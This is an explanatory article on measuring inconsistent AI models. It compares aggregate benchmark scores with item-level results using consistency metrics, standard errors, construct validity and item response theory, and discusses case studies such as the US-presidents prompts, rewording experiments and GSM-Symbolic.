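# Fine-grained tests and aggregate scores for AI models that perform inconsistently

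## The question, and the measurement ideas needed to follow it

Researchers and developers find out what an AI model can do mainly by testing it. Most tests are benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions or tasks, each with a definite right answer or pass condition. Each question or task is called an item or a probe. Developers usually publish an aggregate score, a single number pooled over many items ("90% correct") or many benchmarks. Granular evaluation reports results for single items or narrow skills.

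The choice between fine-grained tests and aggregate scores would matter less if models got easy items right and hard ones wrong. Large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often do not follow this pattern. A model can solve a hard problem and fail an easy one, or answer a question correctly and then miss it when it is reworded. Jaggedness is an uneven profile of abilities, in which a model fails tasks that people find easier than ones it solves. Consistency is how regularly a model answers correctly on repeats and close variants of the same item. (Many papers call this reliability, a word with another meaning in test theory.) When a model is jagged or inconsistent, it is unclear how much a single failed item or a high average shows about its abilities.

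In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2021) illustrated the difficulty with a maths test that gives no partial credit. Someone who gets half the questions wrong may know the methods for only half of them, or may know all the methods but get distracted or tire towards the end. Teachers know both cases well. But the same mark could come from a test-taker who can do every problem but fails half of them at random, in a way nobody can predict or explain. It could also come from one who solves a problem that begins "find X" but fails the same problem when it begins "solve for X". Or the test-taker may have no interest in showing what they know and may be playing a student of some unspecified skill, so that after one accidental mistake they keep making it to stay in character.

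Nostalgebraist argued that people interpret marks as though only the first two things ever happened, and so feel entitled to infer understanding from a score. He thought language models do the other three all the time. His evidence was mostly his own reading of tens of thousands of samples from models far weaker than today's, and he published the essay as an unfinished draft with a note that he no longer endorsed all of it. The play-acting student is also a better analogy for a model that has only learned to continue text than for a later one with extra training in answering questions. The list is still valid without that evidence, because one mark is compatible with several quite different patterns of failure. We have to test a given model to find out which of them it shows, as nostalgebraist went on to do with the order of the US presidents.

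### Competence and performance

Psychologists have faced a version of this problem with infants and animals, which also fail tests for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. They distinguish competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction, and *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies it to machines. For example, poor motor control could explain why babies drop their toys, even if they know that unsupported objects fall. When psychologists staged puppet shows that required no movement from the babies, they stared longer at objects that floated in mid-air, as if surprised.

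Removing the obstacle does not always reveal an ability. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers never speak, perhaps only because their vocal tracts are wrong for it, so researchers raised a chimpanzee among humans and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. After that, Firestone argues, it was safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence. One of Firestone's examples from machine learning is a system that solves college-level mathematics but fails on 1+1+1+1+1+1+1. In principle, the system could have the competence but be unable to show it, like the babies, or lack it, like the chimpanzee. The failed sum alone is not enough to tell which.

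Firestone describes competence as knowledge, a word some people would rather not apply to a machine. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, avoid the word by defining performance as how closely behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They then discuss three ways in which conditions can be less than ideal for a language model. First, the test may demand an extra skill. To test whether a model is sensitive to grammar, one can ask it which sentence is better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", or compare the probabilities it assigns to the two strings. Hu and Frank found that the direct comparison often gave better results, so the explicit question had been testing something besides grammar. Second, a model may have too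 little computation to work with. When one experimental model had to fill a gap in a sentence about making lamps from glow sticks and jars, it ranked the wrong word above the right one after a few internal steps, but reversed the order after more. Third, mechanisms inside a network can interfere with each other. Small networks that had already formed a general procedure for a kind of addition still did badly on new sums until their memorised answers had faded.

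"Ideal conditions" is a vague phrase, and with enough ingenuity one can use it to excuse almost any failure. Millière and Rathkopf count a task demand as an excuse only if it lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the ability being tested. People can still disagree about whether a demand meets these conditions. Language models did well on letter-string analogies (if this string changes to that one, what does MNO change to?) but worse when Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell took this as a sign that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting letter positions, which is a separate weakness. The way to make progress on such a dispute is to remove the suspected obstacle and test again, as the psychologists did with the infants.

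Success can also mislead, because a system can pass a test without the competence being tested. A student can pass by cheating, and a program can look up sums in a giant table without being able to add, so it fails on the first sum missing from the table. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes a less obvious case. Researchers trained models on taxi rides in Manhattan until they predicted the next turn almost perfectly, which seemed to show that they knew the street map. No number of ordinary rides would have shown otherwise, but performance collapsed when the researchers introduced valid but unlikely detours, and a map reconstructed from the models' predictions was full of impossible streets.

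### Two models with the same score

Suppose two models take a benchmark of 100 items. Model A always solves the same 90 and always fails the other ten. Model B solves each item with probability 0.9, regardless of what happened on earlier attempts. Both have an accuracy of 90%, and running the benchmark once isn't enough to distinguish them.

Repeated runs distinguish the two models. The common measures are pass@1, the share of items a model solves on one attempt; pass@k, the share it solves on at least one of k attempts; and pass^k, the share it solves on all k. Model A scores 90% on all three because its results don't change between runs. For model B, pass^4 is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 65.6%, while pass@4 is very nearly 100%.

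| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 90% | 90% |
| pass@4 | 90% | 99.99% |
| pass^4 | 90% | 65.6% |
| pass^20 | 90% | 12.2% |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Share of error due to variance | 0% | 90% |

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduces the outcome consistency measure used in the table. The paper argues that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. (An agent is a model that acts through tools, for instance by running code or changing a booking.) Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the success rate on a task over repeated runs. A task that always succeeds or always fails contributes 1, a task that succeeds half the time contributes 0, and each of model B's items contributes 0.8², or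 0.64. Because a model that fails every task on every run also gets a perfect 1, outcome consistency should be reported with accuracy.

The last row uses a method from *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which splits a model's error into bias, the error of its average answer, and variance, the scatter of its answers around that average. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, model B averages 0.9 on every item. That is 0.1 below the target, so its squared bias is 0.01, and its variance is 0.09. Variance therefore makes up nine tenths of model B's error and none of model A's. On real models, with at least 30 samples per question in most tests, Hägele and colleagues found that variance made up a larger share of error the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took. In the Qwen3 family, that share fell with model size on easy questions and tended to rise,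 though noisily, on the hardest.

A list of the ten failed items is useful for model A. If all ten involve dates, a user can send date questions elsewhere, and the list will still be accurate next week. Such a list is no use for model B, because model B will fail, on average, only one of those ten items again tomorrow. Users can know only its failure rate. However, taking a majority vote over three attempts at each item raises model B's score to at least 97.2%, while model A's stays at 90%.

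Real results fall somewhere between the two. *New Report* (2026), an announcement by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) of its work on the statistics of AI testing, gives two examples. A set of language models averaged roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is logically valid. The models' results on the table problems were steadier for each question and more uneven across questions than their results on the fallacies, so a list of failed questions would be more useful for the table problems.

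The example also shows that a few successes are weak evidence of reliability. Model B has about a two-in-three chance of solving a given item four times in a row, but only about a one-in-eight chance of solving it twenty times in a row. Thinkingbox, a test of business agents, uses twenty runs per task, which would usually reveal at least one failure.

### What averaging removes

Model B's individual failures carry no information about particular items, but its results over many items give a good estimate of its failure rate. The standard error measures the precision of this estimate. It is roughly how far a score typically is from the value that unlimited equivalent items would give. For items marked right or wrong, it is √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the proportion correct and N is the number of items. For a score of 90% on 100 items, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage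 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 84% to 96%. Four times as many items would halve the standard error.

The formula gives a standard error of 3 points for both model A and model B, but the error comes from different sources. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which arises because a model answers the same question differently each time, from data noise, which arises because the benchmark contains only some of the equally good questions it could have included. Model B has only prediction noise, so running the same 100 items four times and averaging the results reduces its standard error to 1.5 points. Model A has only data noise, so its standard error stays at 3 points however many times it is run.

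Whether data noise matters depends on which kind of accuracy one wants to know. The NIST announcement distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. Model A's benchmark accuracy is exactly 90%, but its generalized accuracy could easily be 86% or 94%.

Keeping the item-by-item results makes even a comparison of averages more precise. Two models that answer the same questions tend to do badly on the same ones, and comparing them question by question removes that shared variation. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models scoring near 50% must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant if one compares only their separate averages. Pairing the results by question and averaging several answers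 to each question lowers that threshold to 2 to 4 points. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Standard error describes the score of one model. Measurement reliability describes a test: how far it would give the same scores again if someone repeated it with equivalent items. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a chapter in a textbook on AI measurement, defines it as the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between test-takers. The Spearman–Brown formula shows how it grows with the length of the test. If any two items correlate at r across the models tested, a test of k such items has a measurement reliability of

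k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

The formula can be derived by assuming that every item has a variance of 1 and adding up k items. The part the items have in common is the same in each, so it accumulates and contributes k²r to the variance of the total. The parts specific to each item partly cancel out and contribute only k(1 − r). The formula is the common part's contribution divided by the sum of both contributions.

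Items in a broad test may correlate quite weakly. At r = 0.1, a single item has a measurement reliability of 0.1, which is close to useless for ranking models, but ten items reach 0.53 and a hundred reach 0.92. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on using language models in psychology, gives 0.70 to 0.90 as the usual benchmarks for established human tests. At r = 0.1, reaching 0.70 takes 21 items and reaching 0.90 takes 81. The statistical case for aggregate scores is therefore strong, since a hundred items that are each a poor guide alone can together rank models dependably. This works only if the items have something in common, because at r = 0 adding items does not improve reliability.

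It also assumes that errors are independent, and nostalgebraist's list shows where that assumption can fail. Random lapses cancel over many items. Errors caused by sensitivity to wording cancel if the wording varies between items, but not if every item begins "solve for X". The play-acting student is the worst case because one slip leads to others, so a hundred questions in a single conversation could provide much less evidence than a hundred independent questions. Asking each question in a separate conversation would restore the independence.

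### What averaging leaves

Averaging many items reduces random error but not systematic error, which pushes all the items in the same direction. Suppose a model gets 95% of some kind of question right, but the scoring program fails to recognize some correct answers because of their format, so the model scores 90%. With 100 items, the 95% confidence interval still just includes the true accuracy. With 10,000 items, the interval narrows around the wrong score, to between 89.4% and 90.6%, and excludes the true accuracy.

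Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows this happening in practice. Many evaluations use a language model to judge other models' answers. Messing had three judge models rate 141 answers to prompts from a safety benchmark, then estimated the sources of uncertainty in the average. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. Uncertainty from the choice of judge shrinks only when more judges are added, however many items they rate. In simulations, conventional 95% intervals that ignored such choices contained the true value less often as the number of items grew.

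Faults in scoring can be repaired, but a harder problem arises when the items measure something other than their label. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that allows no calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable, so a high score would not predict how a model copes with larger numbers, however many AIME problems were used. Of the articles they reviewed, 53.4% offered any evidence for the construct validity of the benchmark.

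A score can also mix two abilities. Early tests of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, showed it a few solved examples before the real question, and it did better with more of them. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that it could hardly have learned French from a few dozen translated sentences. Following experiments by another blogger, janus, he concluded that the examples mainly made clear that someone wanted a translation. Without them, the model sometimes produced a blank line or more French instead of attempting a translation, and the average counted those outputs as bad translations. The score therefore partly measured how well the model guessed the task. Reading individual outputs revealed this, but the average and its standard error would not have.

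*From Prompts to Constructs* repeats an old rule of psychology that no measure can be more valid than it is reliable. A measure can be reliable without being valid, though, as a questionnaire for language models illustrates. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) split the questionnaire's items into odd and even halves, correlated the two and corrected for length with the Spearman–Brown formula. The resulting reliabilities ranged from 0.927 to 0.995, higher than those of most human questionnaires. Yet the paper's main finding is that the models' descriptions of themselves did not match their behaviour.

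Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, is more hopeful about pooling. Each benchmark has its own flaws, such as wrong answer keys or questions that leaked into a model's training data, but there are many benchmarks for, say, mathematical reasoning, so by the law of large numbers, pooling them should improve the estimate. This works to the extent that the flaws differ between benchmarks. Pooling won't remove flaws that all the benchmarks share, and leaked questions seem likely to be one of these, since questions from any public benchmark can end up in training data.

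### Difficulty as a number

An average treats all items alike, so a model that fails ten easy items and one that fails ten hard items get the same score. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, avoids this by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the items together, from the whole table of right and wrong answers. In a common version, the probability that a model solves an item is

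P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty))).

Ability and difficulty share one scale, and P is one half where they are equal. The number a sets how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. For a = 1, a model of ability 1 and an item of difficulty 0, P is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 0.73. P falls smoothly as difficulty rises, which provides a baseline for judging jaggedness. The same model should solve an item of difficulty −2 about 95% of the time and one of difficulty 2 about 27% of the time. It should fail the easy item and solve the hard one in only 1.3% of cases. If it does so repeatedly, a single scale of ability does not describe it well.

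The difficulties estimated in such a model, however, describe how hard the questions were for whoever took the test. Statisticians at NIST estimated them for GPQA-Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, from the answers of 22 language models, and found only a weak relationship with the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned. The labels may be a poor guide even to what people find hard. If they are sound, people and language models find different questions difficult, and a failure that looks absurd to a person can be what a curve fitted to language models' answers would predict.

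## The order of US presidents, one fact asked in several ways

Nostalgebraist tested models on the presidents because he disagreed with a chart in an appendix to OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), a paper mainly about how steadily models improve with size. The researchers asked language models of the GPT-3 family who the first and second presidents of the United States were, and measured how much probability each model gave to different names. Tiny models gave the right names no significant probability. Larger models gave most of it to George Washington for both questions, and only still larger models got both right. According to the chart's labels, models answer Washington to both questions at about 100 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and understand the order at 3 billion.

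The paper calls these "phases of learning". It interprets the small models as having trouble with the question itself, and the middle ones as recognising a request for a president but not the difference between "first" and "second". The same appendix reports that the loss on the right answer, a measure of how little probability a model gives it, improved smoothly with size. Distinct phases can appear in the answers even when the loss improves smoothly. Suppose three models of increasing size give John Adams a 5%, 15% and 45% chance of being the second president, and Washington 60%, 50% and 40%. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the right answer's probability, so it falls from 3.0 to 1.9 to 0.8, in equal steps. But the first two models answer "Washington" and the third answers "Adams", so the top answers alone show a jump.

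Nostalgebraist had seen models with fewer than a billion parameters discuss much more obscure topics with some accuracy, so 3 billion seemed a lot for the order of the presidents. In 2021 he tried a different prompt (the text a model has to continue), a plain list of presidents from Washington to Trump with the dates of each term after the name. He ran the whole list through each model once and checked how highly it ranked the correct first token (a word or part of a word) of each new name. He tested the GPT-2 models, which have between 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and four models that OpenAI offered online. The smaller GPT-2 models gave every name a low probability, but the right one was often in their top ten.

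### What each format adds to the fact

To answer OpenAI's question, a model has to recognise that the text is a quiz and a correct answer should come next, connect the word "second" with a place in a sequence, and recall the name. The list makes the first two steps unnecessary, because the earlier lines show what kind of text this is and the model only has to continue from the last name. The list is therefore a better test of whether the model has stored the sequence at all, but a worse test of whether it can use the sequence. A model could have learned the list as a string of text, much as many people can recite the alphabet but can't say offhand which letter is the seventeenth.

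The scoring differs too. OpenAI's labels describe the top answer, while a rank also captures near misses. Counting any first token in the top ten is lenient, though, because the first token of a president's name is usually a first name, and James, John, William and George cover 15 of the 45 presidencies up to Trump's first term. A model that always ranked those four names in its top ten would score on a third of the list without knowing the order. Repeating the test with the list scrambled would show how much of the result came from such guesses, but nostalgebraist left this part of his draft unfinished and it has no such control. He also warned that his results probably would not carry over to other prompts. The experiment shows that the chart's labels describe models answering one kind of question and that a small model's wrong top answer can hide partial knowledge, but it is weaker evidence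 that the small models knew the order.

### Training a model for the test

Nostalgebraist's general complaint was that prompts are a poor way to find out what a model can do. To learn whether a mouse can solve a maze, a researcher puts food at the end, so that the mouse has a reason to use whatever ability it has. Training a model like GPT-3 rewards it for predicting how a text continues, and many texts contain mistakes, so it has no comparable incentive to answer correctly. He proposed "ecological evaluation", in which researchers give the model a direct training signal for the task before they test it. For instance, they can train it on solved examples or build it into an agent that earns rewards for completing the task. They can adjust the whole model, or freeze it and train only a small added part.

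Prompting understates a model's ability when the model misreads the task, as GPT-3 did with some of the French translations. Nostalgebraist thought prompting also overstates the gains from making models larger, because larger models misread fewer prompts and people attribute the whole improvement to greater skill at the task. Fewer misread prompts could explain some of the difference between the 100-million and 3-billion-parameter models on the questions about presidents.

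His main evidence was a comparison in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. With 10 to 100 solved examples in its prompt, GPT-3 did about as well on most tasks as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained for each task. BERT-Large generally saw more examples, though on some benchmarks only a few hundred. Either GPT-3 could do far more than the prompts revealed, or most of its extra size had added little, and he argued that no amount of prompting could settle which was true. He later added that a method published in March 2021, which uses training to tune the prompt, had made GPT-type models competitive with BERT models of similar size.

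In the comments, he responded to the objection that training can fail too, because a model may have an ability that the chosen training method does not reach. He agreed that such a test gives only a lower bound, but said this is true of every test of ability. People sometimes fail a maths exam despite knowing the material, though almost no one gets full marks without knowing it. In his view, training adds an optimisation process, which would miss an easy gain if the model had the ability but did not use it.

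Training could also teach a model new abilities. Nostalgebraist doubted that this mattered much, because researchers had got the benefits of full training by adjusting only a model's bias terms, which he likened to turning existing patterns up or down. The problem is harder to dismiss for a single fact. If researchers train a model on the answer to "Who was the second president?", they can't then use that question to find out what it knew beforehand. They would have to train it on other sequences, such as kings or popes, and keep the presidents for the test.

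### Formats that hide what small models can do

Hu and Levy (2023) later tested parts of this argument with proper controls. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, they compared the two methods from the earlier grammar example, asking a model a question and reading its probabilities directly. They also used both methods to test next-word prediction, where a model that handled the question perfectly would give identical probabilities either way, but the six models they studied did not. Direct readings generally gave similar or better results, and the two methods agreed less the further the prompt was from plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that failing such a prompt is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks a piece of linguistic knowledge. Reading probabilities directly requires access to them, which companies can withhold.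 Two days before a conference accepted the paper, OpenAI removed the option to look up the probability of any chosen token in one of its models.

Awkward formats distort comparisons between models if they lower some models' scores more than others'. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters to see whether such formats hurt weaker models more, as psychologists have found with younger children. On number puzzles and trick questions, they compared answers the models wrote with a forced choice, where the model's answer was whichever of a few fixed options it gave the highest probability. On predicting the last word of a passage and telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, they compared asking the model a question with reading its probabilities directly.

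The less demanding format usually gave better results, and its advantage tended to shrink as models grew. The effect of size on this advantage was statistically significant in three of the four areas. It was not significant for the trick questions, such as finding the price of a coat when a chair costs $10 more and the two together cost $13. The coat costs $1.50, but the larger models strongly preferred the intuitive wrong answer. The Pythia family showed little change with size in three of the four areas. Hu and Frank also tested one model, OLMo 7B, at ten points during its training, and its abilities showed up earlier with the less demanding format.

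Part of the advantage of forced choice could come from guessing. A model that knows nothing will sometimes pick the right option from a few but will almost never write the right answer by luck, so forced choice raises the scores of the weakest models most. The grammar test avoids this problem because guessing gives 50% in both formats. Its result is in the same direction but only just significant, with a p-value of 0.046. The experiments support nostalgebraist's suspicion about the chart. The size at which models begin to answer a question correctly depends partly on how hard the format is for them, so we can't conclude that models learn the order of the presidents at 3 billion parameters.

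Models may still learn in stages. Nostalgebraist's notes suggest he planned to argue that people assume stages, and that finer evidence would show continuous improvement. Later in 2021 he added that performance on some tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, jumped at around 100 billion parameters. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) found stages by examining which features of a question drove the answers of four OLMo-2 models during training. When comparing two entities, the models first relied on frequency and then on position. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters stayed at the second stage. The 13-billion model moved on to the correct method after about 1 trillion tokens of training text, and the 32-billion model after about 400 billion. A steadily rising probability for the right answer could hide such a change of method,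 so fine-grained evidence does not always support the view that learning is continuous.

### Equal training for 61 models

The largest test of the training idea is *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026), which examines why benchmarks can rank models differently even when they are meant to measure the same skill. The researchers suspected that some models had seen more material resembling a given test. They tested 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters on each of 24 benchmarks, once without further training and once after training on up to 50,000 examples from that benchmark's training set.

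Two question-answering benchmarks, Natural Questions Open and ARC-Challenge, ranked the untrained models differently. On Natural Questions Open, Qwen1.5-14B came 50th, well behind the largest GPT-2, a 2019 model with about a tenth as many parameters. After both had the same training, Qwen1.5-14B came 14th and GPT-2 came 49th. Qwen1.5-14B probably ranked so low at first because it was not giving its answers in the form the test required, not because it knew less than GPT-2.

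Zhang and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average over all pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 before training to 0.76 after it. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks went from agreeing on about 76% of model pairs, on average, to 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. A single underlying factor explained 70% of the variation in scores before training and 86% after it.

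Models trained only to predict text provide the best evidence that the benchmark training did not itself create this order. Their ranking by skill at predicting new documents, measured before any of the benchmark training, closely matched their ranking on the benchmarks afterwards (an average tau of 0.78). The match was much weaker, at 0.51, for models that had also been trained to follow instructions.

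The study also partly supports the commenter's objection. Zhang and colleagues left out six benchmarks because of anomalies during training, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. Training does not always draw out an ability, and the high agreement comes from benchmarks where it mostly worked. The method also needs a training set, which many newer benchmarks lack, and models that outsiders can train, which rules out some commercial ones. It measures what Zhang and colleagues call potential, which is useful to someone choosing a model to adapt. Someone who will use a model as it comes needs to know how it performs without the training.

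### The same question in other words

Most people use models as they come and word their questions in many ways. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the wording matters for 13 models. The strongest were GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3 32B, which are well behind the best models of 2026. The questions came from four benchmarks. SimpleQA tests short facts and is the closest to the presidents example. TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions, GSM8K is school arithmetic and MATH-500 is harder mathematics. A language model reworded each question several times without changing its content, including any numbers. Automatic checks removed rewordings that changed the meaning or stayed too close to the original. The researchers turned off random sampling so that a model's answers would differ only because of the wording.

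Average accuracy changed by 0 to 5 points in most cases and by 7.3 at most. Results on individual questions changed much more. GPT-3.5 got 80.6% of the GSM8K problems right in their original wording. Scoring each problem by the majority result across its different wordings changed 5.6% of all the problems from right to wrong and 7.1% from wrong to right. Accuracy rose by 1.5 points, although 12.7% of the results had changed. The share of changed results on GSM8K ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4.1-mini to 17.7% for Qwen-3 0.6B, the smallest model. The same two models were the extremes on MATH-500, with 4.1% and 23.3%.

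The corresponding figures for the factual benchmarks are harder to interpret because a model could also decline to answer. Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA both in the original wording and by majority, yet 23.1% of its results changed. The paper's other figures imply that 5.7% of the questions went from right to not right and another 5.7% went the other way. The remaining changes, about half, were between a wrong answer and no answer.

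A stricter measure counts only the questions that a model gets right in every wording. It resembles pass^k, but each attempt uses a different wording. The table gives the percentage of questions each model gets right in the original wording, then the percentage it gets right in every wording.

| Model | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.1 → 2.1 | 52.3 → 29.8 | 80.6 → 43.4 | 44.8 → 26.2 |
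| GPT-4o | 19.8 → 7.6 | 56.6 → 40.2 | 94.0 → 68.8 | 79.2 → 68.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3 → 25.0 | 76.3 → 58.5 | 94.0 → 70.0 | 94.4 → 84.6 |
| Llama-3 8B | 3.5 → 1.0 | 28.8 → 13.1 | 77.8 → 39.3 | 30.0 → 12.9 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 0.0 → 0.0 | 20.4 → 8.5 | 62.7 → 22.2 | 58.9 → 38.0 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 4.2 → 1.6 | 65.2 → 44.1 | 94.2 → 67.9 | 92.5 → 76.7 |
| Qwen-3 32B, reasoning first | 3.8 → 0.8 | 81.8 → 69.8 | 95.4 → 71.1 | 100.0 → 93.6 |

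The GSM8K column probably overstates how inconsistent the models are. Human annotators agreed with the automatic checks on 92.4% of its rewordings, so up to 7.6% may have changed the question. With an average of 8.4 rewordings per problem, faults at that rate would affect about half the problems if they were spread evenly, and a single faulty rewording can be enough for a model to fail a problem on the strict measure. GPT-4.1's fall from 94% to 70% also conflicts with another table in the paper, in which only 15% of its GSM8K problems had mixed results. Majority results are much less affected, since one faulty rewording is outnumbered by seven good ones. When the researchers repeated the GSM8K test with stricter checks, GPT-3.5's share of changed results stayed between 11.6% and 12.8%.

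Faghih and colleagues also counted the questions that a model got right in at least one wording, which in some cases added 30 points to its original score. They treat these as knowledge that the model has but cannot always retrieve, because a model is very unlikely to guess a free-form answer correctly. This argument is convincing when there are thousands of plausible answers, but it would be less so for the presidents, because there are only a few dozen and each wording gives the model another guess.

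They then tried to recover the hidden knowledge by having models reword each question before answering. On a subset of SimpleQA, six of seven models gave more correct answers. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% of questions, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined far fewer questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 19% to 15%, so its gain came from attempting more questions.

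## GSM-Symbolic, school arithmetic with the numbers changed

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K and replaced the names and numbers but kept the wording. Faghih and colleagues had instead reworded questions and kept the numbers. GSM8K has been public since 2021, so its problems may have leaked into the training data of many models. A model that partly remembers a published solution should do worse when the numbers change, while one that has learned how to solve the problem should still solve it.

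The researchers turned each problem into a template, with a range of allowed values for each number and conditions that keep the answer sensible. They filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 new problems. The conference version of the paper, *GSM-Symbolic* (2025), shows one template beside its original. In the original, Sophie gets out building blocks, stuffed animals and stacking rings for her nephew, then buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys. The model must work out how many balls came in the tube. In the template, Sophie can have another name, the nephew can become a cousin or a brother, and the numbers of the four kinds of toy must add up to the total.

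| | Original | Range in the template | One variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building blocks | 31 | 5 to 100 | 71 |
| Stuffed animals | 8 | 5 to 100 | 47 |
| Stacking rings | 9 | 5 to 100 | 30 |
| Total | 62 | 100 to 500 | 238 |
| Bouncy balls (the answer) | 14 | 85 to 200 | 90 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made harder versions by adding one or two clauses that affect the answer. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. An added clause cuts the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which lowers the answer to $24. A second added clause gives a 25% discount on bills over $10, which lowers it further to $18.

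The last version adds a clause that doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

The study covered 25 models, 21 of them open-weight (anyone can download them) and four from OpenAI. The table lists seven of the models and the percentage of problems each one solved.

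| Model | Originals | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 23.3 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 | 13.1 | 4.0 | 10.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
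| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Of the 25 models, 22 scored lower on problems with new names and numbers than on the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that GSM8K problems had leaked into training data. Based on all their results, they hypothesised that current language models cannot reason logically and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data.

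The added clauses are weak evidence for this, because a longer problem gives a model more chances to make a mistake. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will solve 81% of four-step problems and 66% of eight-step ones, even if it always chooses the right steps. The argument therefore depends mainly on the versions with new numbers and the versions with an irrelevant clause.

### Why 50 variants are not 50 independent items

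All 50 variants of a problem need the same steps, so a model that solves one of them will probably solve the others. The standard error of an 80% score is therefore larger than the 0.6 points it would be if the 5,000 variants were independent items. When Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) re-tested the benchmark in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model got the original and all 50 variants right, or all 51 wrong, on 56 of the 100 problems. On those problems, the 50 answers after the first added almost no information.

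Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If N items come in groups of m, and results within a group correlate at r, they are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent items. With r = 0.5, the 5,000 variants are worth 5,000/25.5, or 196 items, and the standard error at 80% is 2.9 points. Making more variants of each problem would barely help, because the figure can never rise above 200. More templates would. The same applies to other tests built from families of variants, such as Humanity's First Exam.

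The comparison also depends on each model's score on the 100 original problems, which it answered only once. A score of 80% has a standard error of 4 points.

### The re-test with a mixed model

Długosz and colleagues ran 20 of the open-weight models again and analysed the results with a mixed model, a standard tool in psychology and linguistics for data that come in groups. It gives every problem its own difficulty, which the original shares with its 50 variants, and then estimates how much harder or easier the variants are than the originals. If p is the probability of a right answer,

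log(p / (1 − p)) = average level + effect of this problem + shift × variant,

where "variant" is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant. The shift is the same for all problems (a fixed effect), while the effects of the individual problems are random draws from a wider population of possible problems. The name "mixed" comes from this combination.

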